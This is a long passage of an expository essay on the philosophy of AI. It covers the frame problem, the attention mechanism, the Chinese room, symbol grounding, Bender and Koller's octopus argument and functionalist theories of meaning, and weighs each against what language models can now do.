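Another passage in the same paper shows how a regress of rules can end. A teacher tells a learning machine to do its homework. The machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with the stored fact that everything the teacher says is true, and infers the order. It then starts the homework without needing another stored rule to obey, because its builder designed it to act on orders inferred this way.

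The fourth step of the regress allows for this. A person can be trained to apply a rule without a further rule to guide them, and a machine can be built to do so. Saul Kripke later objected that a machine's construction does not settle which rule it is following, since machines are finite and break down. His objection bears much more on whether a machine grasps a rule than on whether it gets the right answers. The regress therefore counts against relying on stated rules alone, but not against every mechanism. A mechanism can still end the regress and give the wrong result. A program that opened the birthday frame whenever it detected balloons would have no regress, but it would wrongly open that frame in a shop that had balloons.

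McDermott thought that people are also imperfect at deciding when to stop thinking. Novice chess players miss consequences that they have all the information to foresee, so a machine that sometimes stops thinking too early is no more illogical than a person. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain where the machine should stop. He was right, but McDermott's point does lower the standard for the machine, since most racing bettors would also overlook a horse's allergy to goldenrod.

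Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars (2005) proposed dividing the work among many specialist processes that run in parallel. Their proposal draws on Baars's theory of the brain as a "global workspace". Each process responds to whatever is relevant to it, and the workspace combines the relevant contributions into a sequence of overall states. No central process has to survey everything, which would help Dennett's third robot. The proposal is less clear about how a specialist in allergies would recognise that a row of flowers was relevant to it. Somebody would have to build in that ability, or the specialist would have to learn it.

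Other researchers tried to do without the stored facts. Rodney Brooks built robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of an internal description of the world, which could go out of date. Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. It responded to each block according to its role at that moment, such as being close enough to kick. Dreyfus thought Agre had understood something about Heidegger's readiness-to-hand that he himself had missed. But he concluded that both approaches "finesse" the frame problem, because the designers had fixed in advance which features could matter.

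### The rabbit's sense of smell

Dreyfus preferred Freeman's model of the rabbit's olfactory bulb, in which each pattern of activity that the bulb settles into is an "attractor", a state or course of activity that a system moves towards from any starting point nearby. For example, if a number x changes at the rate x − x³, it rises towards 1, where the rate of change is zero, when it starts slightly above 0, and falls towards −1 when it starts slightly below. This system has two attractors, with a boundary at 0 between the starting points that lead to each. It sorts starting points into two classes without storing a list of classes or a rule for consulting one.

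In Freeman's model, the changing quantities are the activities of many groups of neurons, and the rabbit's past experience produces the attractors. Dreyfus therefore saw the model as an account of relevance without representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the attractors as a repertoire that classifies possible responses. A hungry rabbit's brain is already disposed to respond to the smell of carrots as an opportunity to eat, so the rabbit need not store the fact that carrots are food and then work out whether that fact applies.

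This process seems to be computable, at least approximately, and the simple system shows why Freeman could run his model on a digital computer. A program can repeatedly add a tenth of x − x³ to x. Starting from 0.2, it gets about 0.219, then 0.240, and eventually reaches 1, as the continuous system does. Small rounding errors shrink near an attractor, but they matter near the watershed, where a tiny difference determines the direction, and in chaotic systems, where they grow. Freeman thought that the bulb's background activity was chaotic, so a simulation would soon depart from the exact course of any particular rabbit's brain. But a real bulb is noisy and wouldn't repeat its own course exactly either. A simulation only has to respond as a rabbit might, which is the standard Turing set for imitating continuous machines. Someone who believes that brains do more than any computation could approximate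 needs an argument from outside Freeman's model.

Attractors also seem unlikely to solve the wide problem. They explain how an animal responds to something it has learned about, but the bettor has to connect an allergy with some flowers and may never have met that combination before. Dreyfus thought that familiarity with how things behave lets people step back and figure out what is relevant in such cases, but the encyclopedia points out that he did not explain how. Michael Wheeler, who shares much of Dreyfus's outlook, proposed a system in which each component's contribution partly determines, and partly depends on, those of many others. Many neural networks fit this description.

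The Dreyfus brothers had noticed the affinity themselves. Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* opens with a remark by Wittgenstein that people may one day conclude that the nervous system holds no copy of a particular thought. Beside it they quote the neural network researchers David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, who thought of information as "evoked" rather than "found".

### Attention as learned weighting

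Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses a calculation known as attention to determine how much each token should draw on the others. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers, which gives a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help to interpret the token, the key describes what information a token offers, and the value is the information it passes on. The full calculation is:

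Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results, so a query and a key that point in similar directions get a high score. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries. Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that add up to 1.

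Take the word "bank" in "The loan paid for repairs to the river bank", and consider only three of the earlier words. With invented scores, the calculation is:

| Word | Scaled score | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.79 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| loan | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

The weights add up to 1 before rounding. The network adds 0.79 of the value for "river" to 0.11 of each of the others, and uses the result to adjust the vector for "bank". If one entry in the values happened to track whether a word relates to water, and were 1 for "river", 0 for "the" and −1 for "loan", that entry would be about 0.68 in the result, which would push "bank" towards its riverside sense.

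A real model performs many such calculations side by side in each of its many layers. Later layers compare vectors that already reflect context picked up by earlier ones, so the same pair of words can get different scores in different texts. Training sets the tables along with the network's other weights, and nobody writes a rule about banks or about when to use attention. Even *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026), a Heideggerian critique of machine learning, grants that attention can pick out relevant features without an infinite regress.

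Attention also has a formal link to attractors. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer et al., 2020) showed that attention is equivalent to one update step of a certain kind of memory network, which moves towards stored patterns. The resemblance to Freeman's rabbit is limited, because the patterns come from the model's current input text, whereas the rabbit's attractors record its past.

### What attention leaves unsolved

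Within the text a model is processing, attention meets much of Fodor's demand. Standard softmax attention gives every token it compares a weight above zero, so nothing is irrelevant in advance. Dennett's second robot ran out of time because it had to prove something about each consequence. A transformer also compares nearly everything with everything, but each comparison is a short calculation and the hardware does many at once. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs up to a million scores for each attention calculation, and one of 10,000 tokens needs up to 100 million.

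Learning also helps with a puzzle Fodor raised about vocabulary. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge changes an astronomical number of particles from fridgeons into non-fridgeons, so the default assumption that most things stay the same looks false. That assumption works only with the right properties. Symbolic programmers chose them by hand, whereas a network develops its features in training, where tracking fridgeons would hardly ever improve a prediction. This explains how a machine could acquire a usable vocabulary, though not what makes a vocabulary right.

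If a prompt mentions both the allergy and the flowering goldenrod, the model has the relevant facts and can add what it has learned about hay fever. Relevance is harder to handle when one of the facts is outside the prompt. *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024) gives the example of a user whose conversation with a chatbot turns nasty on a Friday. The chatbot is unlikely to treat that user any differently on Monday. Notes saved between conversations can help, but something must choose which ones to load before the model has read them, and a search for notes about racehorses may miss one about flowers. The encyclopedia makes the same point about search engines, which can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but only after somebody realises that bananas and mandolins matter. A model that can run its own searches may try several, but it must still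 come up with flowers as a search term.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) calls the current difficulty the "prediction frame problem". It objects that models remain tied to their training data and cannot learn incrementally as language changes. The objection is too strong if it means that models can't use anything new, since a model can use a word that its prompt has just defined. It applies better to the weights of released models, which are fixed and so do not improve when a model handles a surprising case well.

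Attention also doesn't guarantee that the learned weights are right. Training favours whatever helps to predict recorded text or earns approval, so a model should do best with kinds of relevance that people have often written about. For unusual connections it has to generalise, and experiments are needed to show how well it does so. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) restates the frame problem as a prompt in ordinary language and puts it to models. This is a reasonable start, but anyone who writes a short prompt has already left out most facts about the world, so the test mainly measures whether a model can choose from a shortlist.

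### Calculating relevance and caring about it

Shakeri accepts that the engineering works, but he argues that a transformer computes relevance by comparing vectors and does not care about it. "Care" is Heidegger's term for the way people concern themselves with what matters to them, and Shakeri ties it to their awareness that their time is limited. A model doesn't face death in this way, so on his account it has no Care, however well it weighs one word against another.

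It isn't obvious what observable difference a lack of Care would make. Shakeri writes that the difference is "not a capability gap" and that the question is no longer whether the machine can perform the task. Taken at face value, this means that a machine without Care could do everything a person can, so the objection has no bearing on general AI defined by competence. But he also calls AGI a category error and makes claims about what machines will do. He says that the lack of Care helps to explain certain failures, and argues that a system without it cannot recognise when a problem should not be treated as optimisation and cannot challenge its own objectives.

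Shakeri's examples are a medical triage program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients, a policing program that maximises arrests and so concentrates on already over-policed neighbourhoods, and a recommendation program that promotes outrage because it gets clicks. In each case the designers told a narrow system to maximise one quantity, which did not measure the harm. A person who saw only the same numbers might do no better. Shakeri concedes that companies and bureaucracies behave this way too, but says the people in them can at least feel that something is wrong.

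It would be more informative to give a language model the triage designer's instructions and see whether it objects to the goal. It might well object, since people have often written about the dangers of rationing care by cost alone. Shakeri could reply that the model objects only because training rewarded such objections. He may be right, but then his claim no longer predicts what the model will do. A model trained by optimisation also isn't necessarily limited to pursuing the goals it is given, since training may give it a tendency to question bad instructions.

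Shakeri takes better evidence from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who describes patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. This suggests that people need some signal of what matters to solve Fodor's Hamlet problem, the problem of when to stop thinking. Reinforcement learning can give a machine such a signal by estimating how much reward each situation is likely to lead to. Shakeri answers that this signal has the function of emotion without its substance. But a signal with that function should cut deliberation short just as well.

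The rejoinder predicts a difference only if its defenders specify where the substitute fails. It is most likely to fail when nobody has stated what is at stake and the training data contain nothing similar. Researchers could give people and models the same scattered facts about a race, and tell half of each group that the horse's health may matter. If Care is necessary, models should do about as well as people when both get the hint and clearly worse when neither does, and better training should not close the gap.

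## Thought experiments about symbols without meaning

An experiment like that could show whether a machine chooses as well as people do. John Searle thought no such result could show whether the machine understands anything, because a system might give perfect answers and understand none of them. He defended this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) with the Chinese room, which became the best-known thought experiment about AI.

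### The Chinese room

Searle argued against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer running the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. His example was Schank's programs, which used scripts of typical restaurant visits to answer questions about stories. If a man in a story storms out without paying because his hamburger arrived burned to a crisp, such a program can answer that he didn't eat it.

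Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, but there he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. The argument runs as follows:

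1. If strong AI is true, whatever runs the right program understands Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding, and strong AI is false.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of the rules, so Searle concludes that no program would be enough for understanding. A program has syntax (rules about the shapes and order of symbols) but no semantics (meaning). If its output seems to mean something, the meaning is in the minds of the people who wrote the program or who read the answers.

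This conclusion is narrower than it may seem. Searle thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He left open the possibility that other materials could have these powers, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll. He also assumed that the program's answers are perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at any intellectual work, and it doesn't count against general AI defined by competence.

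### The systems reply

The most direct reply is that Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. A single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. On this view the third premise is true but irrelevant, because the whole system runs the program, not the man alone.

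Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The system would then be just a part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either.

That inference is weak. Suppose that someone who barely knows the rules of chess memorises a strong chess program and works through its arithmetic mentally. The process selects excellent moves by comparing their consequences, but the person doesn't know why they are good. So a process in someone's head can have an ability that the person lacks when asked in the ordinary way. Searle could say that choosing moves is mere behaviour and that understanding requires something more. But then the memorising doesn't support his conclusion, and he needs some other reason to deny that the process understands.

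Searle considered whether the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He said the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", and he accused his opponents of assuming without argument that it understands. But his own description assumes that it doesn't. A program that can answer any question about the burned hamburger has to keep track of who ordered it, what was wrong with it and how customers tend to react. The two sides disagree about whether keeping track of all this in the right way amounts to knowing it.

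Searle's comparison with the stomach is more troublesome. Under some description a stomach also processes information, so if inputs, outputs and a program in between are enough for understanding, stomachs seem to understand things. A stomach can't answer questions about hamburgers, but Searle would reply that the Chinese symbols are answers only because the people outside interpret them that way. A functionalist therefore has to explain, without relying on an onlooker's interpretation, what makes it the case that an internal state is about hamburgers.

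### Cameras, limbs and simulated neurons

Defenders of the robot reply propose putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle first pointed out that by adding causal relations with the world, they concede that cognition is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands none of the symbols.

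The concession matters little if the aim is general AI, because a robot controlled by a computer would be enough. The objection in the systems reply also applies to the rest of the answer, because no one expects the part of a robot that matches symbols to know where they came from, any more than they expect a cell in the visual part of the brain to know that its signals started in an eye.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the sequence of nerve-cell firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the computer doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see how the speaker does. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a huge arrangement of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (the junction between two nerve cells). The pipes produce the right Chinese answers, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concluded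 that the simulation reproduces the pattern of firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding. He compared it to a computer simulation of a fire, which nobody expects to burn down the neighbourhood.

But a simulated calculation or chess game is a real one, so Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is like fire, which a simulation doesn't produce, rather than like arithmetic. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) takes the opposite view, that language models duplicate understanding rather than merely simulate it. Searle never identified the causal powers he had in mind, so his answer gives no way to test whether a machine has them. He even agreed that people would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that combined all these features and behaved just like a person, until they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

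### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's argument but thought that engineers could address the problem it raised. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese with nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "zebra" gives the symbols for "horse" and "stripes", and their entries lead only to more symbols. Learning Chinese this way is hard for someone who already speaks another language, although code-breakers have done something similar by relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone learning a first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature, because that would only add more symbols.

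Harnad argues that a purely symbolic system is like someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary alone. It manipulates symbols according to their shapes and can explain a symbol only by producing other symbols. Nothing in the system connects these symbols to the world, so their meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". People's thoughts have meaning without an outside interpreter, so Harnad concludes that thinking can't consist of symbol manipulation alone. He called the task of giving symbols a meaning of their own the symbol grounding problem.

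His proposed solution has three levels. The first holds copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses, which are enough to judge how alike two horses look. The second keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules and everything else. A neural network could learn these features from images paired with names. The third combines the names, so that "zebra" can mean "horse" and "stripes" together. Someone who had seen horses and stripes could then recognise a zebra the first time they saw one, from the description alone.

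Harnad also blamed missing grounding for the frame problem. He described programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly but turn out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. Adding the missing facts, he thought, is like taking a few more turns around the dictionary. Yet in a note he accepted that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind, not for AI in general. Engineers who get the performance they want from symbols alone have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suggested only that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

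### Does adding sensors solve the problem?

Engineers have since built much of what Harnad proposed. Models that accept images contain networks that learn to connect visual features with words, and a robot can use those features to find and pick up a cup. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) reports that Luc Steels had already announced in a paper's title that "the symbol grounding problem has been solved". The survey calls the problem ill-posed, because it arises when designers build a symbol system first and then try to attach it to the world.

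*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) responds to such claims by arguing that calculating over several kinds of input is not enough, because the meaning must be intrinsic to the system, and that even the right behaviour doesn't show that it is. This standard is stricter than Harnad's. In 1990 he proposed testing a grounded system by whether its symbols combine systematically and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. He thought that a system with all of a person's abilities with words and objects would pass what he called the Total Turing Test and would be "grounded in the world", although he allowed that this didn't guarantee subjective meaning. By that test, sensors and learning are the right kind of solution, and a robot's progress is measured by its performance. The stricter standard needs a separate argument about what makes things matter to a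 system.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, doubts that a computational system could begin to ground its symbols. If the mind is a computer whose symbols already have meaning, then some meaning must be innate. If its symbols have no meaning yet, the mind has no thoughts about anything, and he holds that grounding can't start without such thoughts. The second half of this dilemma seems too strong. A network can learn to name horses through a causal process without first intending anything. If acquiring thoughts about the world always required having some already, it would also be hard to explain how evolution produced the first creature that had any.

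Text-only models are the harder case for Harnad, since he had said that all of Chinese literature would not be enough. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT can do more than he expected without grounding. He suggests that language in very large quantities contains helpful regularities, which he calls benign "biases", but he maintains that the system lacks direct sensorimotor grounding and has not changed his view about meaning.

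### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller designed a thought experiment specifically about language models. It grew out of a 2018 argument on Twitter, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which can't see the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

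The octopus manages small talk. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks how B's version works and how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered similar messages that way. A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Later an angry bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what A means, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail here.

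Their argument depends on two definitions. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across. The octopus, like a model trained only on text, observes many examples of e and none of i. They conclude that it has no way to learn which intents go with which expressions. They make the same point about a model trained on Java programs without seeing what the programs do when they run. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to execute a program, because its training data don't contain the information it needs.

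*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that people often run objections of this sort together. They have quite different consequences for machines:

| | What the machine lacks | Would cameras and limbs help? | Does the machine fail at tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The causal powers of a brain | No | No, its answers are perfect by assumption |
| Harnad | A connection between symbols and the senses | Yes, if it learns to identify what its symbols name | Possibly, most of all in vision and robotics |
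| Bender and Koller | Evidence of what speakers intend | Yes, as far as the added data reveal intent | Yes, when speakers need help with something new |

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, adds that Searle meant his argument to apply to neural networks too, whereas Harnad was concerned only with symbolic AI.

### What text-trained models went on to do

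Of the three cases, only the octopus includes a clear prediction of failure. Bender and Koller tested it by giving the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its five replies was to punch the bear and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over one's head. None would have helped. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included "seven" and "six". They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

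Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic was already wrong when their paper came out in July 2020. In May, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in their test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, but GPT-3 had evidently learned something that carried over to new sums. It had not mastered the whole procedure, since it got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right.

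Something similar happened with programs. Alex Gu and colleagues (2024) built a test, CRUXEval, from 800 short Python functions and asked models to predict what each would return without running it. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, was right 81% of the time. This is not a clean test of the argument, because GPT-4 had further training after text prediction and because published code contains checks that pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller foresaw this and called such checks partial grounding, but they thought a developer would have to equip the learner to interpret them.

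If A asked a current chatbot for help with the bear, it would tell A to back away slowly and look as large as possible, and it could explain how to sharpen a stick. It has an advantage over the octopus, which heard only two people talk, because many people have written about surviving bear attacks. The range of the text can matter even if, as Bender and Koller insisted, the amount doesn't. A chatbot can also comment usefully on a catapult that a user has just described. Bender and Koller could reply that current chatbots have more than form to go on, because they also learn from feedback and images. But that reply doesn't apply to GPT-3, which learned to do arithmetic from text alone.

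These results refute the behavioural prediction over a wide range of tasks, but they do not refute the conclusion about meaning if meaning is defined as a relation to something outside the text. Bender and Koller discussed systems that learn to translate without any paired sentences, and wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Every later success can be read the same way. Anyone who always reads successes this way can protect the argument from refutation, but can no longer use it to predict what models will be able to do.

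They also appealed to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and American infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. This is good evidence that children need interaction, but much weaker evidence about learning from form alone, since television has pictures. Text-trained models learn grammar without interaction, so they evidently don't learn language as children do.

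Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that the models succeed and argue that they get around the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded. They compare the set of propositions that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable content in a situation h, P_human(h), with the set that a reader draws from the model's output, P_AI(h). The model avoids hallucination (unsupported output) if every proposition in the model's set is also in the person's (P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)). They hold that failures to meet this condition are intrinsic to the architecture. Their framework also includes a relation for human experience of the world, but their definition of hallucination doesn't use it, so the definition doesn't show that models hallucinate because they lack experience.

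### Finding referents in the structure of text

In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), the computer scientist Anders Søgaard challenged the assumption that text contains no information about what words refer to. He argued that the patterns in which words occur together reflect patterns among things in the world. He also argued that these word patterns are similar enough across languages, and between language and images, to identify what words refer to.

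Suppose an unknown language has three words, P, Q and R. Somebody calculates from texts alone how differently people use them, and finds that P and Q are 1 unit apart, P and R are 4 apart, and Q and R are 5 apart. Somebody else measures how differently horses, zebras and ropes appear in photographs. Horses and zebras are 1 apart, horses and ropes are 4 apart, and zebras and ropes are 5 apart, because people put ropes on horses more often than on zebras. All three distances match only if P is paired with horses, Q with zebras and R with ropes. Real measurements are noisier, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 499,500 distances to help narrow down the matching. Translation without paired sentences works on much the same principle, using two languages instead of a language and photographs.

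The octopus can't do this matching because it has no photographs. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a general form of this objection against Bertrand Russell, who had held that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure. So the distances alone can't determine that P is about horses rather than some other set of things with suitable relations between them.

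Søgaard can reply that the relations are not arbitrary, because text gets this structure from how people encountered horses and ropes. *Understanding AI* (2024) makes a similar point against the octopus, that large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world". Surveyors might visit a coast and draw an unlabelled map that fits no other coast on Earth. Whether the fit or the surveyors make it a map of that coast is a question for a theory of meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes philosophers who emphasise the surveyors' role. They hold that a model's words can inherit reference from the people who used them, much as a schoolchild can refer to Napoleon without having met him.

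Søgaard's argument is more convincing as an explanation of performance. If text preserves much of the structure of the world, a model that learns this structure can reason correctly about bears and sticks whether or not its words refer to them. Bender and Koller's octopus had not learned this structure because they assumed it knew little more than which words appear in similar places.

### Imagining the clerk and the network

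Searle described his method as asking what it would be like if his own mind worked on the principles that a theory attributes to all minds. Such a thought experiment can show that two beliefs conflict, or that people would refuse to apply a concept to a case they had not considered, but it provides no new observations. The Chinese room shows that a person can follow rules for symbols without knowing what the symbols mean. To reach Searle's conclusion, readers must also judge that the whole process understands nothing, and they have no experience of judging anything like it.

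A network with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A clerk working by hand, doing one of these every second without sleeping, would take more than 6,000 years per token. Readers who picture a man leafing through a rule book are imagining something closer to a phrasebook than to a trained network, and their confidence that a phrasebook understands nothing may not apply to the network.

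The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in 1990. In their example, someone in a dark room waves a magnet to test the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, and the person concludes that the theory is false. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Searle answered that the comparison fails because physics explains how waves cause the effects of light, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers of their own. But a computer running a program is a physical thing with causal powers, and functionalists think its organisation determines which ones matter. The Churchlands' example shows that failing to see how understanding could arise in Searle's room is poor evidence that it couldn't, though it doesn't show that a large enough network would understand.

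Bender and Koller used imagination for a different purpose, to work out what an excellent predictor of text would be unable to learn. People's intuitions about concepts can't tell us that. GPT-2 couldn't add three and five, and researchers had to train a larger model on the same text-prediction task to find out that this wasn't a limit in principle.

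## Functionalist accounts of meaning and understanding

GPT-3's arithmetic does not settle whether getting the right answers by a general method counts as understanding. Functionalists think it can if the system's internal states have the right causes and effects. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam was the first to state this view in computational terms, in the 1960s, and later became one of its critics.

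### Putnam's machine tables

Putnam started from the table of instructions that defines a Turing machine. For each state and each input, the table gives an output and the next state. A machine that sells a ticket for two coins needs only two states:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | coin | nothing | B |
| B | coin | ticket | A |

The table defines state B entirely by what leads to it and what it leads to. B amounts to "one coin already paid", but the table doesn't mention payment or specify whether the machine contains brass levers or microchips. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) attributes to the early Putnam the view that a creature's psychological state is a state of this kind in a much larger table. On this view, to be in pain is to be in whichever state has pain's place in the table.

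Putnam's main argument was that different materials can realise the same mental state. If pain were one particular state of mammalian nerve tissue, an octopus could not feel pain, but it very probably can. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), who reject functionalism, set out his inference in *From Maps to Metabolism*. Turing machines can run on different hardware, and psychological states can occur in different organisms. Putnam thought the best explanation of both facts was that a Turing machine specifies an organism's psychological states.

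This is good evidence against tying pain to one kind of tissue, but much weaker evidence that silicon could realise it. Human and octopus brains both consist of living cells, so a critic can accept that pain has many realisations and still insist that all of them must be alive. The argument also doesn't determine how detailed the table must be. A language model and a brain are organised so differently that only a fairly coarse description could fit both.

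### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

David Chalmers used a thought experiment in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) to argue that the material makes no difference. His argument is about conscious experience:

1. Suppose that engineers can make a chip that responds to every signal a neuron receives just as the neuron would, and passes on the same signals.
2. They replace one of a person's neurons with such a chip. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person acts and talks as before.
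3. They go on until no neurons are left. The pattern of causes and effects is the same, so the person still says that ripe tomatoes look bright red.
4. If silicon can't support experience, the person's experience of red must have vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
5. One neuron seems too small a difference to switch experience off.
6. If the experience faded, then halfway through the person sees a washed-out pink and sincerely reports bright red. The person reasons perfectly well but is wrong about nearly everything they are experiencing, which Chalmers finds implausible.
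7. So the experience probably lasts to the end, and any system with the same fine-grained organisation has the same experience.

Searle imagined a similar operation in 1992, but in his version the patient feels their sight shrinking, tries to say so, and hears their own voice report seeing a red object. By assumption, the operation leaves the brain's organisation unchanged, so his description requires the new thought "I'm going blind" to correspond to nothing in the brain and to have no effect on what the brain does.

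The argument assumes that the patient's behaviour stays the same. This follows from how the first step specifies the chips, but specifying them is not evidence that anyone could build them. Someone who believes that neurons do something no chip can reproduce will reject that step. So the argument gives no reason to expect a machine to be competent, though if it works, it shows that a machine with a brain's organisation would also have a brain's experiences.

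Chalmers also assumes that a neuron's internal processes matter only through their effects on the rest of the system. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, the AI researcher Lerchner (2026) objects that a neuron is a living cell connected to the chemistry of the whole body, and that replacing it with a chip that copied only its electrical firing would remove the metabolism that experience needs. Bishop and Nasuto note that in the brain, some ATP, the molecule cells use for energy, leaves the cells and breaks down into adenosine, which reduces firing over a longer period. A neuron's present behaviour therefore depends partly on its metabolic history.

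That makes the first step much harder to carry out, but it doesn't refute the argument. Adenosine affects other neurons, so it is one of the signals the chips must handle. People can still disagree about whether metabolism matters apart from all its effects on signalling, but Chalmers's sixth step is a reason to think it doesn't.

Bishop and Nasuto also describe roughly the reverse experiment, which kept living neurons but not the organisation of a brain. Researchers grew rat neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back motor commands, but the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. A functionalist would have expected the same result, because the neurons weren't organised as they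 are in a rat's brain.

### "Peano" as a place in a network

No part of a language model copies a particular neuron, so the replacement argument doesn't apply to it directly. To credit a model with understanding, functionalists have to show that its states can be about things. The name "Peano" is a useful test because Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician known for his axioms for the natural numbers, died in 1932, and people now know him almost entirely through words, as language models do.

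Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply a conceptual role theory to language models in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). On their account, a state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states. To have the concept of Peano, a system must connect him in roughly the usual way with mathematics, Italy, axioms and the nineteenth century, and draw the inferences people would draw.

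Language models meet this condition quite well, and *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) helps explain why. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, far too many for a model to learn the probability of each separately. A model that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts can, for example, apply what it has learned about one mathematician to sentences about another. A model therefore predicts better if it organises its vocabulary somewhat as people do.

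In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke gave the most effective objection to the view that a name's role determines whom it is about. Many people believe only one thing about Peano, that he was the first to discover the axioms of arithmetic. Apparently Richard Dedekind discovered them first. On that view, these people would be talking about Dedekind without realising it, but they are obviously talking about Peano and are mistaken about him.

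Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they don't claim that conceptual role fixes reference. They point out that words like "justice" and phrases like "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they don't refer to any object. Their theory explains why a model can reason sensibly about Peano, but another theory would have to explain what makes that reasoning about him.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

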